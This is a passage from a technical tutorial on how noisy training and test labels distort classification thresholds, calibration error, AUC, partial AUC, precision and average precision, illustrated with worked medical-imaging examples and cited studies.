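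Few doctors would want a threshold of 0.5 for a serious disease, because missing a patient does more harm than a false alarm. If it does 20 times as much harm, the expected harm is 20p for leaving a case unflagged and 1 − p for flagging it, so flagging is better when p is above 1/21, or about 0.048. The following results are derived from the formula, not from an experiment. With 20% symmetric noise, q = 0.2 + 0.6p, so no case has a noisy probability below 0.2. A hospital that applies its threshold of 0.048 to this model's scores flags every patient, including those who are certainly healthy. It needs a threshold of 0.2 + 0.6/21, or about 0.23. Even a negative flip rate of 5% puts every score above 0.048.

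Tripathi and Hemachandra (2019), in *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise*, make the same point in general form and add a small example. Every case has a clean probability of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.25, so the right decision is to flag none. Symmetric noise at 30% raises the probability to 0.38, and the same threshold then flags every case. The average cost, in their units, rises from 0.15 to 0.20.

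Balanced accuracy is an exception. Menon and colleagues note that its best threshold on the clean probability p is the prevalence, and its best threshold on the noisy probability q is the share of cases labelled positive. The two thresholds always pick out the same cases. In the earlier training set with 5% prevalence and 20% random flips, 23% of the images were labelled "diseased", and a noisy probability of 0.23 corresponds to a clean one of 0.05. A developer can therefore set this threshold by counting labels, without knowing either flip rate. Menon and colleagues also prove that, if the noise can take any form in their setting, no other measure with a single best threshold on p allows this.

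### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies: among cases that it scores at 0.8, about 80% are positive. The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the cases into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the actual share of positives in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

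ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share of positives in bin b − average score in bin b|.

For the 1,000 cases in the table above, ECE is 0.118, even though the model ranks them perfectly by risk. This is because the model is well calibrated to the recorded labels, not the true ones. Symmetric noise moves both high and low scores towards 0.5. If 20% of labels are flipped, a patient with a 95% chance of disease gets a score of 0.77, and one with a 5% chance gets 0.23.

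This has clinical consequences even when nobody acts directly on the model's positive predictions. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, points out that imaging systems send low-confidence images to a physician. A model that label noise has made underconfident therefore sends physicians too many images.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured the effect of label noise on a text model that reads a message, such as a support ticket, and picks one of several answers. They corrupted the labels of 2,818 training messages, left the labels of 1,065 test messages unchanged, and compared accuracy with *confidence*, the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. They tested both symmetric noise and class-conditional noise, in which a flipped label always changes to the wrong answer that models trained on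 clean labels are most likely to pick.

| Training noise | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| symmetric, 10% | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 | 6.4% |
| symmetric, 20% | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 | 13.1% |
| symmetric, 40% | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 | 24.4% |
| tempting answer, 20% | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 | 8.9% |

At 10% label noise, accuracy hardly changed while confidence fell by 11 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) didn't reveal the drop either. It was slightly lower than without noise, because it uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, and the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident. A report on calibration should therefore also give the signed gap.

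The formula predicts that 40% symmetric noise should multiply confidence by about 0.6, taking it from 93.5% to 56%, which is close to the measured 54%. But the training program also adjusts the model's confidence using a slice of the training data, and that slice contained wrong labels too. No run separates the effect of this adjustment from the effect of training on noisy labels. Each noisy row is a single run, and a language model wrote all the messages and their labels, so the direction of the change is better supported than its exact size.

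*LWCal* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split between ordering and probabilities in nine small two-class datasets with 10% to 40% of the training labels wrong. Its random forests (large collections of decision trees) had an average AUC of 0.900 and an ECE of 0.188 on clean test labels. Refitting the scores to correct labels, without changing the forests, reduced ECE to 0.057, so most of the calibration error could be repaired after training.

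### Moving the threshold

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on a validation set with verified labels, separate from the test set. This requires no model of the noise, and the set can be much smaller than a training set because it is used to estimate only one number. It can't be tiny, though, because with 50 verified positives, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

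Noisy validation labels are unsuitable for choosing the threshold because they reproduce the same error. If the labels for the 1,000 cases above were as noisy as the training data, the model's expected accuracy against them would be 83.7% at a threshold of 0.5 and 80.5% at 0.3. A developer who relied on these figures would keep 0.5 and lose 8 percentage points of true accuracy.

A developer without verified labels can estimate the flip rates and calculate the threshold from them. Menon and colleagues show how to do this using the model's scores. If some cases are certainly positive and others certainly negative, the lowest noisy probability equals ρ₋ and the highest equals 1 − ρ₊. In practice, they suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles, because a single odd case can distort a minimum or maximum. They also suggest taking the percentiles from cases that the model did not train on, which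 need no labels.

They tested the method by flipping 20% of positive and 40% of negative training labels. On a two-class version of MNIST, the error rate was 4.06% with estimated flip rates and 4.05% with the true ones, compared with 3.63% for a model trained on clean labels. On a spam dataset, the three error rates were 10.8%, 10.3% and 6.5%. Using estimated rather than true flip rates made little difference on either dataset. The larger increase in error on spam, compared with training on clean labels, came mainly from worse probabilities. Their ordering also got worse, with AUC falling from 0.975 to 0.951, and changing the threshold can't correct the ordering.

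Novello and Tonello compared corrected and uncorrected decisions. On a breast cancer dataset, they flipped the labels of 10% of one class and 30% of the other, then subtracted the known flip rates from the network's outputs, which amounts to moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. With two of their three loss functions, this raised accuracy from 92.1% to 95.6%, compared with 98.2% without noise, so the threshold accounted for more than half of the lost accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 114 cases, in which 3.5 points is four patients. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correction changed accuracy by about a point or less and lowered it in two of six cases.

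The threshold that maximizes accuracy depends only on the difference between the flip rates, so an equal error in both estimates cancels. At a low threshold, the error does not cancel. In the example with 20% symmetric noise, where a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, a developer who estimates the noise at 23% sets the threshold at 0.256. This corresponds to a clean probability of 0.093, about twice the intended 0.048. An estimate of 17% gives a threshold of 0.201, and the model flags almost everyone. When misses matter much more than false alarms, even a small set of verified labels is probably more useful than a formula with uncertain inputs.

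### Recalibrating the scores

*Recalibration* fits a function that turns the model's scores into better probabilities, so the original threshold applies again. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and histogram binning replaces each score with the share of positives in its bin. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling moves scores toward or away from 0.5 but leaves 0.5 itself unchanged, so it can't undo a shift caused by unequal flip rates.

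All of these methods need labels, and wrong labels can make calibration worse. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, trained models on the original labels of four tabular datasets, then recalibrated them using labels from two to four simulated, error-prone annotators. On the HMDA dataset, Platt scaling raised the true ECE from 0.064 to 0.140.

Their correction inverts the line from the start of this section. Each recorded label, 1 or 0, becomes (label − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). With 20% symmetric noise, a positive label counts as 1.33 and a negative one as −0.33. These values aren't probabilities, but averaging them recovers the true share of positives, so a bin with 23% positive labels averages 0.05. Hanada and Futami estimated the flip rates by comparing annotators' answers on the same cases, and Platt scaling with the corrected labels reduced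 ECE on HMDA to 0.020. Temperature scaling, however, increased ECE on one dataset even with corrected labels. The correction also assumes that annotators err independently and no more often on difficult cases, which is doubtful for medical images.

Evaluating on noisy labels can also hide the damage they cause. Hanada and Futami recalibrated an animal-or-vehicle classifier on human labels for CIFAR-10 photographs. ECE fell from 0.028 to below 0.005 when measured against those labels, but rose when measured against the dataset's reference labels. Correcting the labels reversed both changes.

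*LWCal* recalibrates a model without estimating flip rates. It fits a step function, as isotonic regression does, but gives less weight to cases whose labels strongly disagree with the model's predictions, which makes it a softer version of small-loss selection. At 20% noise it cut ECE from 0.197 to 0.074, while ordinary isotonic regression on the same noisy labels reached 0.151. At 40% noise its ECE was 0.198, slightly worse than the 0.185 without recalibration, because the labels disagree with the predictions so often that the weights carry little information.

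### Models that have memorised their labels

The formulas describe a model that has learned the noisy probabilities. If 20% of the labels on clearly healthy images are wrong, such a model gives each of those images a score of 0.2. A network that has memorised its training set, as the one in Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST experiment eventually did, gives most of them a score near 0 and the mislabelled fifth a score near 1. Its scores on new images may not follow the formulas either. If nearly all of those scores are close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changes few decisions, and the remaining errors come from ranking images in the wrong order.

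A model that is too simple causes a different problem. Menon and colleagues warn that a linear logistic model can give scores arbitrarily close to 1 at any noise rate, so the range of its scores can't be used to estimate the flip rates. They recommend a flexible model, tuned by how well it predicts the probabilities of held-out noisy labels.

Forward correction already accounts for label noise during training. With the right transition matrix, the network's output estimates p, so 0.5 is the right threshold for accuracy, and lowering it to 0.3 would correct for the same noise twice. Small-loss selection and DivideMix also correct for noise, but they change the training labels in ways that no fixed pair of flip rates describes, so the safest way to choose their thresholds is with a verified validation set.

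A histogram of scores on held-out cases is a partial check on whether a model has learned the noisy probabilities. With 20% symmetric noise, such a model should give almost no scores below 0.2 or above 0.8. If half the cases score below 0.05, the model has learned something else, and a threshold calculated from the flip rates will be wrong.

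## AUC: what it measures and how it behaves under label noise

AUC is the most common measure that depends only on the order of a model's scores, so it can help distinguish poor ranking from a misplaced threshold. It is the area under the *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic"), which plots sensitivity against the *false positive rate* as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The false positive rate is the share of healthy cases that the model flags, or one minus specificity.

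### Computing AUC by hand

In an invented test set of seven images, the three diseased ones score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four healthy ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold past one score at a time gives the points of the curve.

| Threshold just below | Newly flagged image | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | diseased | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | healthy | 1/4 | 1/3 |
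| 0.6 | diseased | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | healthy | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | diseased | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | healthy | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | healthy | 1 | 1 |

The curve steps up for each diseased image and right for each healthy one. Each step to the right adds a strip of width 1/4 to the area under the curve. The four strips have heights 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, which sum to 3, so the area is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

Counting pairs gives the same number. The diseased image at 0.9 scores higher than all four healthy ones, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. That makes 9 of the 12 possible pairs, or 0.75. AUC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a model below 0.5 tends to rank positives below negatives.

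AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, because every pair contains exactly one positive and one negative. If the test set held each healthy image twice, 18 of 24 pairs would be in order, so AUC would still be 0.75. It doesn't depend on a threshold either, because it only compares scores with each other. Halving every score would leave the same nine pairs in order, even though the model would then flag nobody at a threshold of 0.5.

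AUC is independent of prevalence only if the mix of patients within each class stays the same. A hospital where many healthy patients have old scars that resemble disease will measure a lower AUC than a screening programme using the same model. AUC estimates are still imprecise for rare classes. With the 23 or so dermatofibromas in DermaMNIST's test set, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.06.

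### Several classes or several findings

One chest X-ray can show several findings, so researchers usually calculate an AUC for each finding, comparing images that have it with images that don't, and then take the plain average (the *macro-average*). *RadSight* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 82 diseases and other findings on X-rays and CT scans, using a language model that also reads images. Its smaller model averaged 81.10%, but ranged from 63.80% for thyroid nodules to 98.85% for its best category. Pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal clot in the lung, reached only 64.95%, yet the average gives it the same weight as every other finding.

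When each image belongs to exactly one of several classes, as in the skin-lesion data, researchers can calculate an AUC for each class against all the others combined. This makes the AUC depend on the class mix again. If most of the other images show ordinary moles, the AUC for melanoma mainly measures how well the model separates melanomas from moles. Adding vascular lesions to the test set could raise that AUC if they are easier to tell from melanoma. Averaging the AUCs for every pair of classes avoids the problem but requires many more comparisons.

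### Noisy test labels pull AUC towards 0.5

Suppose some test labels are wrong and the noise is class-conditional. As before, α and β are the shares of wrong labels among the images labelled "diseased" and "healthy". Menon and colleagues proved that

noisy AUC = (1 − α − β) × clean AUC + (α + β)/2.

A short proof comes from Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*. Noisy AUC compares a random image labelled "diseased" with a random image labelled "healthy". Such a pair can be of four kinds, where A is the clean AUC:

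| Image labelled "diseased" | Image labelled "healthy" | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| diseased | healthy | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| healthy | diseased | αβ | 1 − A |
| diseased | diseased | (1 − α)β | 1/2 |
| healthy | healthy | α(1 − β) | 1/2 |

Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the products gives the formula. The chance is exactly 1/2 in the bottom two rows because class-conditional noise flips labels at random within each class, so two diseased images with different labels are, on average, equally likely to score higher.

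When α + β is below 1, the multiplier is positive, and it is the same for every model tested on the same labels. The model with the higher clean AUC therefore also has the higher noisy AUC, apart from sampling error. Menon and colleagues call AUC "immune" to corruption in this sense, although its value can still change a great deal.

For example, in a test set of 1,000 images with 10% prevalence, randomly flipping 20% of the labels in each class leaves 80 diseased and 180 healthy images labeled "diseased", so α = 180/260 = 0.692. The 740 images labeled "healthy" include 20 diseased ones, so β = 20/740 = 0.027. The multiplier, 1 − α − β, is 0.281, so a clean AUC of 0.90 is measured as 0.61. The table compares this case with others.

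| Prevalence | Diseased images with the wrong label | Healthy images with the wrong label | Multiplier | 0.90 appears as | 0.80 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 20% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.515 | 0.511 |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0% | 5% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Prevalence does not affect AUC when the test labels are clean, but when they are noisy, both prevalence and the kind of label error matter a lot. Labeling software that misses a fifth of the true findings barely changes the measured AUC, while software that reports false findings in 5% of healthy patients lowers it considerably, because those patients make up almost a third of the group labeled diseased.

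At 10% prevalence and 20% flips, the AUC gap between the two models shrinks from 0.10 to 0.028. Telling them apart as reliably as on clean labels would take a test set roughly 13 times as large. A developer could reverse the formula to recover the clean AUC, but the result is very sensitive to the estimated noise rate. Suppose 26% of the images are labeled positive and the noisy AUC is 0.612. A noise estimate of 18% gives a clean AUC of 0.81, the true rate of 20% gives 0.90, and an estimate of 22% gives 1.08, which is impossible because AUC cannot exceed 1.

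### Balanced error has the same property

*Balanced error* is the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate, or one minus balanced accuracy. Noise therefore multiplies its distance from 0.5 by 1 − α − β, as in the earlier formula for balanced accuracy.

The formula holds because, with wrong labels, each noisy error rate combines the model's results on healthy and diseased images. The noisy miss rate is (1 − α) × miss rate + α × specificity, because a healthy image labelled "diseased" counts as a miss when the model correctly classifies it as healthy. The noisy false positive rate is similarly (1 − β) × false positive rate + β × sensitivity. In the sum of the two noisy rates, both true error rates are multiplied by 1 − α − β.

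Menon and colleagues derive the AUC result from the one for balanced accuracy. If each positive's score is used in turn as the threshold, and a case exactly at the threshold counts as half flagged, AUC equals twice the average balanced accuracy, minus 0.5. In the seven-image example, the average is 0.625, so AUC is 2 × 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.75. Noise shrinks balanced accuracy's distance from 0.5 by the same factor at every threshold, so it shrinks AUC's distance from 0.5 by that factor too.

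They also prove that, among weighted sums of the miss rate and the false positive rate, only those with equal weights have noisy values that are linearly related to their clean values at all noise rates. Label noise can reverse the order of two models ranked by sensitivity alone. At the same α = 0.692, a model with a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has a measured sensitivity of 0.28 on the noisy labels, while a model with 0.70 and 0.30 has a measured sensitivity of 0.42, because it flags more of the healthy images that carry the wrong label. Their balanced accuracies on the noisy labels are 0.61 and 0.56, which is the correct order.

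Other measures can share the property under special forms of noise. Menon and colleagues give the example of precision multiplied by recall, which has the property if the only errors are positives labelled as negatives.

The theorem also applies to training. With a flexible enough model and enough data, the scores that maximise AUC on noisy labels also maximise it on clean ones, whether or not the flip rates are known. In Menon and colleagues' tests with 20% of positive and 40% of negative training labels flipped, AUC on MNIST fell only from 0.991 to 0.988. On a small dataset called Segment, AUC stayed above 0.999 while balanced error rose from 0 to 3.24%. Most of that error probably came from the placement of the threshold, since the ranking was almost perfect.

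### Noise that depends on the image

The proof fails for instance-dependent noise, because mislabelled images are no longer a random sample of their class. Suppose a test set has 100 diseased and 900 healthy images, and the annotators miss 30 subtle cases of disease but label everything else correctly. One model ranks all 100 diseased images above the healthy ones, with obvious and subtle cases in random order. A second model ranks the 70 obvious cases highest and scatters the 30 subtle ones among the healthy images.

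| | Clean AUC | AUC on the annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks all diseased images first | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Ranks only the obvious ones first | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The worse model scores higher because it makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Training on labels from those annotators would tend to produce such a model.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out how much of the earlier theory survives. They first considered noise whose rate f varies between images but is the same for both classes and always below 50%. The best classifier for accuracy is then unchanged, but the best classifier for balanced error is not. If p is the clean probability and q the noisy one, then

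p > t exactly when q > t + f × (1 − 2t).

The correct threshold on q is independent of the image's flip rate f only when t = 0.5. Minimizing balanced error requires t to equal the prevalence. At 10% prevalence, the threshold on q should be 0.14 for a clear image with f = 0.05 and 0.42 for an ambiguous one with f = 0.40, so no single threshold is right for both.

For AUC, they found conditions under which the noisy probabilities still rank cases correctly:

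- the flip rates depend only on where a case stands in the true order of risk;
- they are highest for cases with a clean probability near 0.5 and fall off towards both ends;
- the flip rate for positives minus the flip rate for negatives never rises as the risk rises;
- the two rates sum to less than 1 for every case.

The second condition fails in the earlier example, where a clear image drops below a less risky but ambiguous one. The condition requires an image with a clean probability of 0.20 to have no more label noise than one with 0.30, but in that example it had far more.

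Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is weaker than the identity for class-conditional noise, because it only bounds a model's shortfall from the best possible clean AUC in terms of its shortfall from the best noisy AUC. With 10% prevalence, 25% of cases labelled positive and flip rates that sum to 0.8 for the most ambiguous cases, the bound is about ten times the noisy shortfall. A model within 0.01 of the best noisy AUC could be about 0.10 below the best clean AUC, so the guarantee doesn't show which of two ordinary models is better.

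Whether the conditions are realistic depends on how the labels were made. Human readers make more mistakes on ambiguous images, which fits the second condition. Software that extracts labels from reports makes mistakes on unusual wording, which may have little to do with how ambiguous the image is.

### Symmetric losses

The theorem applies to AUC, the fraction of correctly ordered pairs. Training needs a smooth substitute, usually a loss ℓ(z) on the difference z between the two scores in a pair. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) showed in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* that the choice of substitute can remove the immunity to label noise.

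The reason is the pairs whose two images belong to the same true class. Each such pair is equally likely to occur in either order, so on average it contributes half of ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z). For the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), that sum is 1.39 when the scores are equal and 3.10 when they differ by 3. Training can therefore reduce the loss by pulling scores together, which is unrelated to ranking diseased images above healthy ones. With a *symmetric loss*, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. For example, the sum is always 1 for the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z). These pairs then add only a constant to the average loss, so the scores that minimize it on noisy labels also minimize it on clean ones.

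Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 examples in which 35% of the positive labels and 45% of the negative labels were wrong, then tested them on clean labels. On a spam dataset, two symmetric losses, the "unhinged" loss 1 − z and the sigmoid loss, gave average AUCs of 0.909 and 0.860 over 20 runs. The logistic loss and squared error, which are not symmetric, gave 0.792 and 0.736. When the training labels were clean, the losses performed about equally well. With larger image networks, however, the unhinged loss did very badly on balanced accuracy, and the sigmoid loss lost AUC on CIFAR-10 as training continued.

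Symmetric losses also have a drawback when training applies them to single cases instead of pairs. The ideal output then shows only whether a case's probability is above 0.5, so the probability can't be recovered and the formulas for moving a threshold no longer apply.

### The best AUC anyone could reach

An AUC of 0.90 may be poor for one task and close to the limit for another, because some cases are uncertain however good the model is. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, published in September 2026, estimate that limit from *soft labels*, which give each case a probability, such as the share of a large panel of readers who call it positive. For two random cases with clean probabilities p and p′, and prevalence π,

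best AUC = 1 − average of min{p(1 − p′), p′(1 − p)} / (2π(1 − π)).

The minimum is the chance that, of the two cases, the one less likely to be positive is positive and the other is negative. Even perfect knowledge of the probabilities can't prevent this error. For the 1,000 invented cases in the section on thresholds, whose probabilities ran from 0.05 to 0.95, the best possible AUC is 0.905 and the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.853.

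Real soft labels are often distorted, for instance because readers are overconfident. Ushio and colleagues assume that the distortion preserves the order of the cases, apart from some random noise, and correct it by fitting a step function to one ordinary label per case. In a simulation with 10,000 cases and 20% prevalence, the corrected estimates were close to the true limits. The uncorrected ones were off by about ten times the width of the confidence interval.

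The true limit for a real dataset is unknown, so they test an estimator by adding more noise to the labels. If a share ν of the labels is replaced with random labels at the same prevalence, the new best AUC must be (1 − ν) × the original best AUC + ν/2, which is Menon and colleagues' formula with ν in place of α + β. An estimator whose results don't follow this formula is wrong. None of the six real datasets in the comparison is medical. The method also needs ordinary labels that are right on average at each level of risk. If the readers make the same systematic errors, the method estimates the limit on how well a model can agree with those readers.

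### NVUM and DivideMix on chest X-rays

Chest X-ray research has long used AUC, so it offers a useful check on results reported as accuracy. In *NVUM*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained models on the NIH chest X-rays, whose labels software had extracted from reports, and tested them on two manually labelled collections, OpenI and PadChest. The NVUM method keeps a running average of the model's outputs for each training image and penalises the model for departing from what it learned early in training. It also adjusts the average for how common each finding is, so that common findings don't dominate rare ones.

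| Training data | Method | Mean AUC on OpenI | Mean AUC on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | CheXNet (standard network) | 83.69% | 83.29% |
| NIH | DivideMix | 70.92% | 76.18% |
| NIH | NVUM | 88.65% | 85.55% |
| CheXpert | CheXNet (standard network) | 76.64% | 78.12% |
| CheXpert | DivideMix | 69.36% | 65.72% |
| CheXpert | NVUM | 77.99% | 80.96% |

DivideMix was almost 16 points more accurate than ordinary training on the tissue images in LNMBench, but here its AUC was 7 to 13 points lower than the standard network's. Changing the decision threshold can't close this gap, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. After training on NIH, DivideMix's AUC for emphysema on OpenI was 54.81%, not much better than chance, compared with 82.37% for the standard network. After training on CheXpert, its AUC for pneumonia on PadChest was 40.53%, which means that more often than not it ranked a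 patient with pneumonia below a patient without it.

Liu and colleagues blame small-loss selection, which discards correctly labelled examples of rare findings, as it did with the skin lesions. X-rays with several findings are also difficult because one image can have a correct label for effusion and a wrong one for pneumonia, so accepting or rejecting the whole image makes little sense.

The size of the gap deserves some caution, because the DivideMix scores come from a paper proposing a competing method, and DivideMix wasn't designed for this kind of task. The test images also come from different collections, so the scores partly reflect how well each model performs on images from new hospitals. On a third test set, 1,962 NIH images each relabelled by at least three radiologists, the differences between the methods tested, which didn't include DivideMix, were much smaller. For pneumothorax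 (a collapsed lung), ordinary training reached 87.0%, Co-teaching 87.3% and NVUM 88.9%. For masses and nodules, the figures were 84.3%, 82.0% and 85.5%.

### RadSight: different decisions, same AUC

The RadSight experiments show how much a model's decisions can change while AUC stays the same. Liu and colleagues asked their model 18 yes-or-no questions about each patient's CT scan, one per disease. They trained it once with the natural mix of answers, about 4.2 negatives for every positive, and once with equal numbers of each.

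| Training mix | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 1 to 4.2 | 83.75% | 30.38% | 79.69% |
| Balanced, 1 to 1 | 71.65% | 71.92% | 79.04% |

Balancing the training examples more than doubled sensitivity but lowered accuracy by 12 points. Before balancing, the model never predicted four of the 18 diseases. Across diseases, sensitivity changed by a median of 51.2 percentage points and AUC by a median of 0.5. The mix of training examples had mostly shifted the scores up or down without changing their order.

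This experiment had no label noise, but class-conditional noise shifts scores in a similar way, so the result supports using AUC to compare models trained on noisy labels. It also shows a weakness of AUC, because the first model scored slightly higher than the second even though it missed 70% of the positive cases. A hospital that bought the first model because of its AUC and did not adjust the threshold would get a very poor diagnostic tool.

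### Where AUC misleads

The model in the previous section's 1,000-case example reaches the best possible AUC, 0.905, yet it finds only 32% of the positives at a threshold of 0.5, and its probabilities are far too low. AUC reveals neither problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

AUC can also be higher for the worse model when two ROC curves cross. Suppose model D's curve rises in a straight line to a sensitivity of 0.70 at a false positive rate of 0.05, then runs straight to the top right corner. Model E's curve passes through a sensitivity of 0.30 at the same false positive rate and 0.95 at a rate of 0.30. The table shows the results of applying both models to 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

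| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.825 | 0.846 |
| Patients found with 495 false alarms (5%) | 70 | 30 |
| Patients found with 2,970 false alarms (30%) | 78 | 95 |
| Share of AUC from false positive rates above 30% | 75% | 81% |

E has the higher AUC, but a clinic that can follow up about 500 false alarms would find more than twice as many patients by using D. AUC averages sensitivity equally over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so most of the area comes from thresholds at which the model flags more than 30% of healthy people. Few screening programmes would tolerate that. If one model's curve lies above the other's everywhere, that model has both the higher AUC and the higher sensitivity at every false positive rate.

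AUC also ignores how serious each error is. A pair in the wrong order counts the same whether the patient has an aggressive cancer or a harmless cyst, and the formula doesn't account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

A given AUC also does not imply a particular balance between false negatives and false positives. RadSight's AUC was similar for pneumonia (74.53%) and for kidney stones recorded as "renal calculus" (75.56%). But at the thresholds that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, sensitivity was 83% and specificity 54% for pneumonia, compared with 56% and 84% for the stones.

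### Partial AUC and sensitivity at a fixed specificity

*Partial AUC* measures the area under only the part of the curve that matters for the task. The one-way version, which Xie and colleagues describe, restricts the false positive rate to a chosen range. Up to a rate of 0.05, the area is 0.0175 for D and 0.0075 for E. Dividing by the width of the range gives an average sensitivity of 0.35 for D and 0.15 for E, so D is clearly better in this range. The two-way version also sets a minimum sensitivity, so it compares only the lowest-scoring positives with the highest-scoring negatives, which are the hardest cases.

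Sensitivity at a fixed specificity is simpler still. The clinic decides how many false alarms it can handle, say 5% of healthy people, and the developer reports the sensitivity at that point, 70% for D and 30% for E. For a disease that doctors must not miss, the developer can fix the sensitivity and report the specificity. Either figure translates directly into numbers of patients, but it describes only one point on the curve and needs many test cases. With 100 negatives, for example, the five highest-scoring ones determine the threshold. The developer should set the threshold on separate data, because one chosen on the test set automatically meets the target specificity there but may not meet it in the clinic.

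Both measures lose the immunity to class-conditional noise, because a fixed false positive rate on noisy labels corresponds to different clean rates for different models. They are also vulnerable because they focus on high-scoring negatives, which tend to include diseased patients labeled "healthy". With 10% prevalence and 20% of the test labels flipped, 28% of model D's apparent false alarms at a measured false positive rate of 5% would be patients who have the disease. Its measured sensitivity at that point would be about 19% instead of 70%. Xie and colleagues apply the same observation to training, using a "reversed" partial AUC that they liken to small-loss selection. In evaluation, the high-scoring negatives are the test images whose labels most need rechecking.

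## Precision, recall and average precision when positives are rare

A screening clinic needs to know how many of the patients a model flags really have the disease. That share is the model's precision, and it falls steeply as the disease becomes rarer, while AUC stays the same. Write π for prevalence, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. Correct positive calls make up πs of all cases and false alarms make up (1 − π)f, so

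precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 10,000 patients and a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

| Prevalence | Patients found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe a commercial detector of pulmonary embolism with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of scans show an unexpected embolism, its precision is only 37%, meaning that 37% of its alarms are correct. They add that studies submitted to regulators commonly have a prevalence of about 50%, at which the detector's precision would be 95%.

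### The precision-recall curve and average precision

The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. *Average precision* summarises it by weighting the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there:

average precision = Σ (R_k − R_(k−1)) × P_k,

where R_k and P_k are recall and precision after the k highest-scoring cases. Recall rises only when the next case is a positive, so average precision is the mean of the precisions at the positives' places in the ranking.

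The seven test images from the earlier AUC example rank in the order diseased, healthy, diseased, healthy, diseased, healthy, healthy. Precision at the three diseased images is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, and average precision is their mean, 0.756. If the test set held each healthy image twice, the precisions would be 1, 2/4 and 3/7, and average precision would drop to 0.643, while AUC would still be 0.75.

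A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 and a precision-recall curve that is flat at the prevalence, so its average precision is about equal to the prevalence. An average precision of 0.40 is therefore far better than chance for a disease with 1% prevalence but worse than chance on a test set that is half positive.

Average precision approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, which software packages compute in different ways. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn against joining distant points with straight lines. Suppose one threshold gives 10 true and 10 false positives (precision 0.50) and the next gives 20 true and 80 false positives (precision 0.20). Halfway between them, a model would have 15 true and 45 false positives, a precision of 0.25, but a straight line gives 0.35. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict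 organ-level complications in cancer* uses the name "average precision" for a straight-line area, so the same name can refer to slightly different calculations in different papers.

With several classes, *mean average precision* (mAP) is the unweighted mean of each class's average precision, computed with that class as positive and all others as negative. If every image belongs to exactly one of K classes, a random ranking scores about 1/K. In object detection, mAP also depends on how closely a predicted box must overlap the true one, so detection mAP isn't comparable with classification mAP.

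### F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Two other popular measures work at a single threshold. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the counts of true and false positives and negatives,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between the decisions and the true classes:

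MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

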